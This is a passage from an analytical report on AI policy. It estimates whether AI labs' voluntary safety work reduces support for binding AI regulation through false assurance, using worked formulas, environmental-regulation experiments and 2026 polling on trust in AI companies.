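The break-even point is the gross benefit divided by the law's risk reduction. Here it is 0.3 ÷ 2, or 15%, so the work would do net harm only if it lowered the law's chance of passing by more than 15 percentage points. That is impossible if the chance was 15% or less to begin with. If the chance was 10%, for example, eliminating it would add 0.2 points of risk, which is less than the 0.3 points the safety work removes. Someone who thinks strict rules never had much chance can therefore rule out net harm without measuring anyone's beliefs.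 Christiano held a similar position, that in most of the settings where voluntary policies had come up, the likely alternative seemed to be less action.

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Deduction, in points | Deduction as a share of gross benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess belief | 20% | 5% to 40% | 0.015 to 0.12 | 5% to 40% |
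| Sensitivity | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.6 | −0.02 to 0.12 | −7% to 40% |
| Passage | 0.5 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.006 to 0.12 | 2% to 40% |
| Law's risk reduction | 2 points | 0.5 to 5 points | 0.015 to 0.15 | 5% to 50% |
| Gross benefit | 0.3 points | 0.05 to 1 point | 0.06 throughout | 6% to 120% |

Doubling any one of excess belief, sensitivity, passage or the law's risk reduction doubles the deduction, so the most important factor is the one an estimator knows least about. Sensitivity deserves special attention because it is the only factor that can change the deduction's sign. If reassurance makes people want the law slightly more than they otherwise would, the effect adds slightly to the benefit.

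Gross benefit doesn't affect the size of the deduction, but it is the only input in the table that can make the work harmful when changed alone. If the gross benefit is 0.05 points, the ordinary deduction of 0.06 exceeds it. Ellen and Cotton-Barratt also differed most on this input.

Errors also compound. If excess belief, sensitivity, passage and the law's risk reduction are all twice their central values, the deduction is 0.96 points, more than three times the gross benefit. If all four are half their central values, it is less than 0.004 points. A critic and a defender whose estimates of each differ by a factor of four, which isn't much given how little anyone knows, will get deductions that differ by a factor of 256.

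### Laws that safety work makes likelier

If safety work makes some laws more likely to pass, it deserves credit for them. The credit is the rise in each law's chance multiplied by the law's risk reduction, so the whole estimate becomes:

net benefit = gross benefit − deduction + credit

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues for a positive credit. If-then commitments, like those in safety frameworks, tie particular safeguards to particular capabilities. The paper describes two main expected benefits. Trying out the commitments builds agreement on a possible framework for regulation, which belongs in the credit. The commitments also help developers plan which safeguards they will need and by when, which belongs in the gross benefit because it would reduce risk even if no legislature ever acted.

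Visible safety work may earn credit for making one law more likely and a deduction for making another less likely. Suppose it raises the chance of a mild reporting law by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a strong law by 3. If the mild law would cut risk by 0.2 points and the strong law by 2, the credit is 0.02 points and the deduction is 0.06. Legislators would pass more AI laws on average, but risk would rise by 0.04 points. Counting the laws that followed a voluntary commitment would miss this increase.

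Double counting is a serious danger because many estimates of a lab's benefit already include its influence on policy. Anthropic has given $40 million, half of it in July 2026, to Public First Action, a nonpartisan organization that promotes AI safeguards. The money is for public education and policy work, and the group may not use it to influence elections. An estimator might reasonably credit Anthropic with part of the benefit of any law the group helps pass. But if the estimator credits Anthropic again for the same law because its safety framework served as the template, the two credits could add up to more than the law's whole benefit.

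An estimate can also deduct false assurance twice. Suppose an estimator asks experts how likely a law would be if Anthropic did not exist and compares their answer with the law's actual chance. The difference already includes any false assurance, along with the donations, the template and everything else Anthropic does. A further deduction would subtract the same harm again. The formula is for estimates that add up separate parts, such as the value of a lab's filters or its research on monitoring, and leave out the reactions of voters and legislators.

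### The break-even point for a recent pledge

In most cases nobody has estimated a voluntary step and the law it might displace on the same scale, but Anthropic's announcements of 30 November 2026 are an exception. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Its CEO, Amodei, also proposed a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

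Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are fairly short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, the estimates were 2 weeks and 4 weeks. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of results are not independent. All of these figures are for the direct delay and exclude any change in the chance that a law passes.

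If risk falls in proportion to the delay, which is a crude assumption, the break-even point is the shorter delay divided by the longer. For the 14-day wait, Gould and Bostock's figures give 37 ÷ 126, or about 29 points, and Lifland's give between 18 and 26 points. Anthropic's experiment would therefore do net harm only if it did a lot of damage to the proposed law. The break-even point would be lower if only Anthropic waited and a rival took the lead in the meantime.

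These ratios also omit an overlap. If the 60-day rule passed, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add nothing, so the voluntary wait helps only if the rule fails. If the rule has a 40% chance of passing, the expected benefit of the voluntary wait is 60% of 37 days, or about 22 days. Each percentage point taken off the rule's chance lowers the expected benefit by 1% of the 89-day difference between the two waits, or 0.89 days. The break-even point is therefore a drop of about 25 percentage points instead of 29.

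The training delay has a much lower break-even point. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A fall of between 1 and 5 points in the chance of the 60-to-90-day rule would cancel that benefit, and a rise of the same size would double it. A rise is quite possible, since Anthropic announced the delay together with a call for legislation. Lotz reported that OpenAI echoed the call. The delay's direct effect is so small that its influence on policy could easily matter more. The delay may also have benefits that aren't measured in days, and it could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days if Anthropic uses the extra weeks to fix a serious security flaw.

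The answer also depends on which policies the estimator includes. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He reads Amodei as seeming to believe that the right choices at home could be enough. If Lifland is right, readers who are persuaded otherwise by Amodei's essay have false assurance about the policy with the most at stake. If this false assurance lowered the chance of an agreement that would gain three years by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about eleven days, roughly four times the direct effect of the training delay.

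### One lab's share

In the worked example, the whole 3-point fall in the law's chance counted against one lab. But several labs publish safety work, and the general impression that the industry is behaving responsibly may reassure a legislator. If one lab causes a third of the fall, its deduction is a third of 0.06, or 0.02 points, and its net benefit is 0.28.

A lab's marginal effect is the difference between the law's chance of passing with the lab's visible safety work and without it, given what the other labs do. Suppose three labs publish safety frameworks and the law's chance of passing falls by 3 points in total. If one framework is enough to reassure legislators, each lab's marginal effect is zero, because the other two frameworks would have reassured them anyway. If legislators relax only once every leading company has a framework, each lab's marginal effect is the full 3 points,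 because any one of them could have prevented the whole fall by not publishing. In that case the three marginal effects add up to 9 points, three times the actual fall.

The last lab to adopt a safety framework could therefore do much more harm through false assurance than one that adopts early, even if the last lab's framework is better. Researchers have tested by experiment whether people respond this way to the share of firms taking part. But if the early lab's framework prompts others to write theirs, the early lab is also partly responsible for the reassurance those later frameworks give. An estimator who counts this against the early lab should also credit it with the risk that the copied safeguards remove.

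The marginal effect is the right figure for a lab deciding whether to publish or a researcher deciding whether to join. It works poorly for dividing responsibility among labs, because their marginal effects may add up to zero or to several times the total effect. One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a participant's marginal effect over every order in which the participants could have joined. With three identical labs, it assigns each lab 1 point of the 3-point fall, whether the first framework or the last one caused the reassurance.

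An estimate for a whole lab, rather than part of its work, also needs a realistic account of what would have happened without the lab. Had Anthropic never existed, many of its staff would probably have worked at other AI companies, and some would have produced safety research there. If rivals' work would have lowered the law's chance of passing by 2 points anyway, and the chance falls by 3 points with Anthropic, then Anthropic's share is 1 point. The estimator should also subtract the benefit rivals would have produced from Anthropic's gross benefit. Making this subtraction only for false assurance will overstate the company's net benefit.

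One lab's work can also create false assurance about its competitors. A legislator who reads a careful risk report from one company may assume that others take similar precautions. If they don't, the legislator's excess confidence counts towards the reporting lab's deduction even if the report is entirely accurate, because the report caused it. This could be especially harmful, since binding rules would reduce risk most at companies that take few precautions voluntarily.

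### Ranges, and the chance of a positive effect

With inputs this uncertain, a single figure for the deduction would be misleading. An estimator can instead give several possible policy effects and a probability for each. The probabilities here are again illustrative, and the law would still cut risk by 2 points:

| Effect on the law's chance of passing | Probability | Effect on risk, in points |
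|---|---|---|
| Rises by 3 points | 20% | 0.06 lower |
| No change | 40% | None |
| Falls by 3 points | 35% | 0.06 higher |
| Falls by 20 points | 5% | 0.40 higher |

The average effect is an increase in risk of about 0.03 points, a tenth of the 0.3-point gross benefit. The median effect is zero. The safety work has a 5% chance of doing net harm, since only a 20-point fall exceeds the break-even point. Nearly half of the expected harm comes from that unlikely case, so leaving it out as far-fetched would make the estimate of harm much smaller. An impact estimate needs the average effect, but the LessWrong commenter's statement about Anthropic, like the 5% figure, is about the chance of passing a threshold.

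The inputs may also be related. If advanced AI is very hard to control, a lab's safety work probably achieves little and a law that slows everyone down achieves a lot. Suppose control is equally likely to be fairly easy or hard. If it is fairly easy, safety work removes 0.55 points of risk and the law would remove 1. If it is hard, safety work removes 0.05 points and the law would remove 3. The averages are still 0.3 and 2, and a 3-point fall in the law's chance still reduces the average benefit by 0.06 points, to 0.24. But if control is hard, the deduction is 0.09 points, which is more than the 0.05 points of risk the safety work removes. The work therefore has a 50% chance of doing net harm, which someone who looked only at the averages would miss.

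## Experiments on voluntary company action and support for regulation

Voluntary safety work can displace a law only if some people want the law less after they hear about the work. Researchers can test this by describing a voluntary effort to some people but not to others, or by asking the same people before and after they hear about it. Nearly all such experiments concern the environment, and their results conflict. One group of researchers found that voluntary action cut support for strict rules by as much as 20 points out of 100, while others found small falls, no change, or small rises.

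### Six environmental issues

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies can head off strict laws by making modest improvements first. The three Stanford University researchers chose six possible US regulations. Five would ban genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides (which may kill bees), plastic packaging for food and drink, wind turbines where birds might be at risk, and the sale of bluefin tuna. The sixth would require new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon.

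Each participant first read short arguments for and against a regulation and gave an opinion, which the researchers placed on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then read about a voluntary programme that did less than the regulation would, and answered again. The researchers randomly varied the programme's breadth and depth. A broad programme included every firm in the industry, and a narrow one half of them. In the tuna programme, fishing companies agreed to stay out of 40% of the waters where bluefin live if the programme was deep, and 20% if it was shallow. Finally, the participant read about the same programme with its breadth switched and answered a third time.

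Malhotra and colleagues ran the experiment on four groups. The first was members, donors and email subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation charity. The second was people who had signed an online petition asking Congress to act on climate change. The third approximated the US adult population, and the fourth was federal, state and local officials. The table shows how far support fell when every firm joined. The figures for petition signers are ranges because they varied with the order of the issues.

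| Group | Year | People | Fall, deep programme | Fall, shallow programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 2013 | 2,374 | 20 points | 14 points |
| Petition signers | 2014 | 1,722 | 17 to 19 points | 10 to 13 points |
| US public | 2014 | 1,708 | 10 to 11 points | 10 to 11 points |
| Officials | 2015 | 923 | 11 points | 9 points |

Support for regulation fell most among activists, which suggests that committed campaigners may not keep up the pressure. But activists also had more support to lose, since people who never wanted a ban could not stop supporting one. Programmes that only half the firms joined had little effect on support in most cases.

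In 2016 the researchers asked another 608 officials about several levels of participation. Support for regulation fell by 1 point when 55% of firms took part, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. The last 5% of firms accounted for 5 of the 13 points, so in an industry of twenty equal firms, the last one to join would cause more than a third of the fall. This fits the idea that the last AI lab to adopt a safety framework does the most to reassure legislators.

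It is hard to say where AI companies would fall on this scale. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that seven companies signed a set of commitments in July 2023 and that the total later reached fifteen. A legislator who regards those fifteen as the whole industry is like an official told that every firm has joined. Another, who has in mind a Chinese developer or a start-up that didn't sign, may think participation is closer to 75%. If the environmental figures carried over, the commitments would reduce support for a bill by 13 points among legislators who hold the first view and by 5 points among those who hold the second.

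### Breadth, depth and the order of the questions

The weak effect of narrow programmes is partly a result of the experiment's design. *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports results separately for people who read about the broad programme first and those who read about the narrow one first. Among Audubon affiliates who had just read that every firm would act, a programme with half the firms hardly changed support for regulation from its original level. Among those who read about the narrow programme first, it cut support by 6 points if it was deep and 3 if it was shallow. Action by half the industry seems to have looked weak to people who had just read about action by all of it.

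The clearest test uses only each person's response to the first scenario of their first issue, when they had nothing to compare it with. In those responses, a narrow programme cut support by 6 to 8 points among Audubon affiliates and by 4 among officials, while a broad one cut officials' support by 9. These figures are less precise because they rest on fewer responses. But the first scenario is closer to legislators' situation, since they rarely hear about half an industry's efforts straight after hearing about a whole industry's. Partial participation may therefore be more reassuring than the main results suggest.

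The test of depth has the opposite problem, because no participant compared a deep programme with a shallow one on the same issue, as they did with broad and narrow ones. Few members of the public know whether 20% of bluefin waters is a lot, and their support for regulation fell by about the same amount whether the companies offered 20% or 40%. Readers of AI safety frameworks have much the same difficulty judging how much a company is offering. These results give some support to Campos's worry that legislators could not tell a strong framework from a weak one, though officials and activists did respond a little more to the deeper programmes.

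Asking people's opinions beforehand could also have distorted the results, by prompting them to show that they had taken in the new information. Malhotra and colleagues tested this in March 2018 with two further experiments, one on insecticides with 2,016 people and one on tuna with 2,012. Only some participants were asked for an opinion beforehand. The voluntary programmes reduced support by roughly the same amount whether or not people had been asked, so the earlier question does not explain the fall.

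### How much of the fall is false assurance

Some of these participants had good reason to change their minds. If every tuna company really stays out of 40% of the waters, a ban does less good, and a person may reasonably decide that it is no longer worth the lost jobs. The experiments measure the combined effect of warranted and false assurance, so the deduction can't include the whole fall in support.

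The public's indifference to the depth of the programme suggests that some of the reassurance was false. Closing twice as much water to fishing presumably protects more fish, so people responding only to the protection should have been more reassured by the deeper programme. They seem to have responded largely to companies doing something at all. But this doesn't show how much of the reassurance was false. The deep programme may have justified a fall of 10 points and the shallow one a fall of 5, or neither may have justified any.

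Even a moderate fall in support can turn average opinion against a law. Suppose, as an invented example, that support is 70 among activists, 54 among the public and 44 among officials, and that each group has a third of the power. The weighted average is 56, so opinion favours regulation. If a broad, deep programme lowers support by 20 points among activists and by 11 in each of the other groups, the average drops to 42 and opinion is against regulation. If average support had started at 75, the same fall would have left it at 61, still in favour.

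### Experiments that found little effect, or a rise

In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), the law professors Kim, Macey and Underhill describe two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance goals. The experiments used publicity from real companies and regulations that legislators had proposed or passed.

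The first experiment tested whether Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste affected support for bills that would require a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Only some participants read about the pledges. Some were also told that Coca-Cola had supported such a bill, and others that it had opposed one; it had done both, in different places. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bills. They made the company seem more moral and credible, but did not make it better at persuading people to support or oppose a bill.

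This result is mildly reassuring about AI labs that campaign on legislation, because it suggests that a reputation for responsibility does not give a company much influence over voters. Kim and colleagues point out that it is weak evidence about companies that lobby regulators directly. An AI lab also has more expert authority on AI than Coca-Cola has on waste collection, so voters may defer to it more.

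In the second experiment, the researchers tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They returned to neonicotinoid insecticides, a subject on which few people have firm views and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect. They described Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals, added praise from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone some arguments against regulation. Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who read about Walmart than among those who did not, and it rose by about 5 points when the researchers compared the same people's answers before and after.

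Two opposing effects seem to explain this small rise. Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the regulations, a belief associated with more support. Critics of AI labs have the first effect in mind. It may have been present but outweighed, in which case an estimator should enter both a deduction and a credit instead of two zeros. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the researchers randomized the information about Walmart and not the beliefs.

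Walmart is only one company, so a rise in support is compatible with the large fall that Malhotra and colleagues found for whole industries. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry test and got a different result. They found no effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and that result was only marginally significant.

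Inattention might explain part of the gap, but the effect was still small among people who passed the attention check. By 2023 people may also have become more cynical about corporate promises, or so used to them that one more made no difference. Both teams' results for the public are hard to dismiss, because Malhotra and colleagues found a substantial fall in three separate samples, and Kim and colleagues designed their study to make such a fall as likely as possible to appear. An estimator should probably treat 10 points as the top of the range for the public, not the middle. Kim and colleagues did not test officials or activists, so the larger figures for those groups still stand.

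### Laws that copy the voluntary step

Dana and Nadler (*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, 2019) found in two studies that news of a company's changed practices can increase support for legislation, with effects that depended on a person's political orientation. They had hypothesized that people might conclude business was handling the problem and a law was unnecessary, or that the company's action might instead alert them to a problem that needed one. Kim and colleagues, who appear to be describing this research, call the increase moderate and say it occurred mainly among conservatives.

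The most important difference from the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues is probably the law people were asked about. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the practice a company had just adopted. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which seems to describe the same project, gives the example of McDonald's ending its use of eggs from caged hens and a law banning the cages. Once McDonald's has made the change, the law looks affordable, and its main effect is to make other companies do the same. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went well beyond what the companies had offered. For example, a company making its bottles from 70% recycled plastic doesn't show that anyone could do without plastic bottles.

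The number of companies that act could also matter. If only one has acted, a law would still change a good deal, but if all of them have, a law requiring the same thing would change little and only a stricter one would add much. The political difference also makes sense on this account. Conservatives are more likely to worry that a rule will hurt business, so they learn more than liberals do from a large company's willingness to adopt the practice. Neither explanation fully accounts for the results, since Walmart's efforts slightly raised average support even though one of the three regulations was a full ban.

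For AI, this suggests that safety frameworks increase support for laws requiring every developer to publish and follow one, but may reduce support for much stricter laws, such as a compulsory waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. Denicolò's model, in which a firm shows that a rule is affordable, leads to a similar conclusion. The experiments add that ordinary voters may respond this way too, not only a government weighing costs and benefits. A poll showing that safety frameworks increase support for "AI regulation" would therefore be weak evidence about support for the strict laws that critics fear losing.

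### Overconfidence without a loss of support

Shortly before a Swiss national referendum on a climate law, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) gave some members of a representative sample of 2,051 people the chance to invest in a climate-conscious fund. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023). The fund resembled a placebo, because participants seemed to overestimate its effect on the climate, but not a dangerous one, because the chance to invest did not reduce support for the law. Real voting and investing across Switzerland showed a consistent pattern.

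In the terms used for estimating the deduction, these investors had excess belief but a sensitivity close to zero. This is a reason to check whether anyone's political views changed before counting misplaced confidence as harm.

Another advantage of the study over the American ones is that its participants were about to vote on an actual law. But a referendum campaign may make opinions harder to move, because voters have already heard the arguments for weeks. The participants were also deciding what to do with their own money, and people who learn that a company has promised to protect them may react differently from people who have made a small contribution themselves.

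### Experiments on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI companies' safety commitments change support for regulating them. The closest is a small part of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 about whether AI systems could have feelings. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel. They then rated their support for the project from −2 to 2.

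One group heard nothing more. A second heard that the company had safeguards to make painful or negative experiences for the AI less likely, and a third heard that it had none. Among the public, 42% of the first group supported the project, compared with 48% of those told about safeguards and 21% of those told there were none. Across researchers and the public together, hearing that there were no safeguards lowered the average rating by about 0.9 points, while hearing about safeguards made no statistically significant difference.

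People who were told nothing may have assumed that a large company would have safeguards, so hearing that it did added little, while hearing that it didn't came as a shock. If people think the same way about AI risk in general, a lab's published safety work gives them little extra confidence, because they already assumed the lab was doing something of the kind. Their confidence may still be too high, but it would not count against the benefit of the lab's safety work, which did not cause it. The harm would then come from not telling people when safeguards are missing.

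The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Among the public alone, the average rating was 0.21 points higher with safeguards than with no information. That is about 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the data are consistent with anything from a 1-point fall to an 11-point rise on that scale. The safeguards also protected the AI from suffering rather than protecting people from the AI. Participants rated a project, not a law, and someone could be happier with a project because it has safeguards and still want the government to regulate it.

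Many people seem to want both voluntary safeguards and regulation. In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that developers should start to implement safeguards now, and 66% agreed that governments should regulate AI with subjective experience now. If both figures hold for the whole population, at least half of it must agree with both statements. These people don't see the two as simple substitutes, at least before anyone tells them that the safeguards are in place.

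*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent study in seven countries, asked participants to judge AI rules that differed in several respects. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority, and safety to innovation. For AI in the workplace, though, they had no clear preference between government and private authority, which leaves some room to persuade people that companies can regulate themselves there.

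The same study found no significant association between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. If false assurance strongly affected voters, the people who trust these firms most would probably want less regulation, so the finding is some evidence that sensitivity is low. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who trust technology firms may differ from others in ways that hide the effect. People can also trust a firm's products or competence without believing that its safety work makes a law unnecessary.

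### Applying the environmental results to AI

Everyone in these experiments read about the voluntary programme, whereas most voters never read about a safety framework. If a programme lowers support for regulation by 10 points among people who hear of it, and a quarter of voters do, support falls by 2.5 points overall. Officials who work on AI are much more likely to have heard of safety frameworks, so the experimental figures need less adjustment for them. But legislators may hear from AI companies for years, whereas participants read one paragraph once, and repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect.

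The scenarios also asked participants to suppose that the companies would keep their agreements. Real audiences can doubt this, and anyone who knows that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally has a reason to. Doubt should make voluntary action less reassuring, so the falls in support for regulation were probably larger in the experiments than they would be in practice. But people who don't doubt the companies are the most likely to have false assurance, since AI companies can change their frameworks at will.

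Environmental harms also tend to build up gradually, so an agreement by half an industry might prevent about half the damage, but a single careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe. People who understood this would take little comfort from a partial agreement, and the share of the industry taking part might affect their support for regulation even more than it did for tuna and insecticides. Others might be as reassured as the participants were, though they would have less reason to be.

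AI is also newer to most people than plastic waste, and views on it may be easier to change. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release brought AI to wide attention. Most of the officials supported government oversight. Democrats did so more consistently, but Republicans shifted towards majority support between the two surveys. Views that changed that much in a year could presumably change again, in either direction.

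All these studies measure attitudes, so estimating the effect on a law's chance of passing also requires the separate passage factor. The earlier worked example used an assumed 6-point drop in voter support from false assurance. That is within the experimental range for the public, but it looks high because some voters never hear about safety work and some of the reassurance is warranted. Support fell by 9 to 13 points in the only two samples of officials, so the harmful effect could be larger among them. However, most of those officials were local, and only about one in ten in the first sample worked at the federal level.

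### The missing experiment

The obvious next step is to run such an experiment on officials, using real AI safety frameworks. It would have three groups. The first would read an accurate account of the frameworks, including what the companies have promised, who checks it, and how easily they can change it. The second would read a flattering account consisting of true statements from the companies' publicity, without the caveats. The third would read nothing about the frameworks. Critics and defenders of the companies should both approve the accurate account in advance, since they would otherwise dispute it afterwards.

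Officials would then rate their support for two specific laws, one that makes existing frameworks compulsory and one that goes well beyond them. The environmental experiments suggest that the flattering account could raise support for one law and lower it for the other. The officials should also estimate how likely the companies are to catch a dangerous model before releasing it. If the flattering account raised this estimate but left support for the laws unchanged, the officials would resemble the Swiss investors, whose misplaced confidence did not reduce their support for regulation. Because stating support for a law takes little effort, the researchers could also offer each official a briefing on the bill and count how many accept.

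Comparing the accurate and flattering groups would show how leaving out the caveats affects support for a strict law. The comparison between the accurate group and the group that read nothing is harder to interpret, because many officials will already have heard about the labs' safety work. An accurate account might raise support among those officials by correcting false assurance, and lower it among the others by giving them warranted assurance. The researchers should therefore ask each official beforehand what they have heard, and report results separately for those who had heard about the work and those who hadn't.

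Suppose the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference in support between two groups, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 35 points. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 35² ÷ 5² ≈ 770,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Three groups would need about 2,310 officials. Malhotra and colleagues received complete answers from 923 of the 10,200 officials they invited in 2015 and 608 of 10,397 in 2016, or 9% and 6%. At those rates, the AI experiment would need between 26,000 and 40,000 invitations. Their lists contained 62,158 and 55,854 officials, so this is feasible.

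But most of the answers would come from local officials, who have little say over frontier AI. In the 2015 sample, only about 5% of the invited state and federal officials completed the survey. Inviting every state and federal official on that list would have produced about 1,350 answers, or 450 per group, enough to detect a difference of 6.5 points but not one of 5 points.

Asking officials for their views before they read anything would greatly reduce the number of people needed. If their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, the researchers could adjust for the first answer and would need about 390 people per group, or 1,180 in all. State and federal officials alone could then supply the sample. The 2018 checks on tuna and insecticides suggest that the extra question would distort the results only slightly.

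The effect of the missing caveats alone may well be smaller than 5 points. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 2,140 people per group, or 1,090 if participants also answer the question beforehand. There aren't enough willing state and federal officials for that, but an online survey of the public could easily reach that number. It would make sense to run both a large public survey to measure how much the caveats matter and a smaller survey of officials to check whether the people who write the laws react the same way.

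## Surveys of public trust in AI companies' safety claims

Visible safety work can reduce voters' support for a law only if it reassures them, and most Americans polled in 2026 said they were not reassured. They distrusted the people who run AI companies and wanted the government to set the rules. This limits the harm false assurance can do through voters, but there may still be some, because nobody knows how much lower trust would be if the companies published nothing.

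### How reassured Americans are

The most direct question comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults in September. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and that 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. From these figures, at least 42% of adults had followed the news and were still worried. But a call for a slowdown may itself alarm people, so the poll doesn't test whether a calmer announcement would have reassured them.

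Trust in the industry's leaders is also low. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. These findings are less direct evidence of trust in safety claims, since a person can doubt a chief executive's motives and still believe that the company's safety tests work.

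In June, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 9.1% thought the proposals were meant primarily to protect the public and 43.3% primarily to benefit the companies. Another 14.8% thought the two motives were equal, and 32.8% were unsure or lacked the information to say.

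Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The government and Anthropic were in a public dispute over a new model at the time, so party loyalty may have affected the answers. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 38% of Republicans chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic, though Democrats also trusted the government more.

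In the Reuters/Ipsos result, 73% of adults worried that the companies had done too little, so at most 27% could think the labs have the danger under control. That is a rough ceiling on excess belief, because the 27% also includes people who had no opinion or never thought AI was dangerous. For the 20% assumed in the earlier worked example to be right, about three quarters of everyone who wasn't worried would have to be unworried because they misread the labs' safety work. For American voters in late 2026, 20% therefore looks high, and the 40% at the top of the earlier range is impossible.

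This ceiling applies only to people who are fully reassured. Safety work might also move someone from wanting a ban to wanting an inspection scheme, and that person could still tell a pollster that the companies should do more.

### Voluntary or compulsory

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June. It usually asked them to choose between two policies and gave the strongest objection to each. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), reports that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Voters aged 18 to 34 were more evenly divided, with 50% preferring required review.

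Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Verasight found 89% support for independent review before the most powerful systems are deployed. Verasight's question seems to have had no "not sure" option, which probably raised its figure. An organization that wants regulation may choose questions that favour it, but the general preference for compulsory rules is too large and too consistent to be the product of one pollster's wording.

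The effect of a voluntary alternative on support for a compulsory rule matters more here than the overall level of support. The institute also asked about a formal pre-release review process without offering an alternative, and 65% supported it while 19% opposed it. The result was almost the same, 65% to 22%, when voluntary review was offered as an alternative. The wording differed, and nobody told these voters that a voluntary scheme was already working well, but the comparison suggests that merely offering a voluntary scheme draws very few people away from a compulsory one.

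Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% of voters chose the ban. Only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards. Many voters presumably preferred the ban to nothing and the standards to the ban, so they hadn't changed their minds. But a campaign for a very strict law could lose much of its support once a moderate law was available. If safety frameworks make moderate laws easier to draft, they could weaken support for strict ones in this way without giving anyone false assurance.

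### How much people care who writes the rules

The seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random, so that researchers can measure how much each feature affects the choice. In December 2025, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to keep people safe or to encourage innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

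People were 2.9 percentage points less likely to choose a proposal if technology firms, rather than governments, developed the rules. They were 12.5 points more likely to choose it if its aim was safety rather than innovation. The reduction for company rules was 4.6 points in policing, 3.4 in warfare and a statistically insignificant 0.6 in the workplace. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred company rules.

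The 2.9 points is a somewhat low estimate of the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same kind of author and people had to choose on other grounds. In the remaining pairs, the government's proposal won roughly 52.5% of the time, still a much narrower margin than the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24%. Part of the gap must come from the countries surveyed and part from the design, since the institute asked about authorship by itself, while people in the conjoint experiment had to weigh it against other things they cared about. The conjoint result may be closer to how voters judge a real bill.

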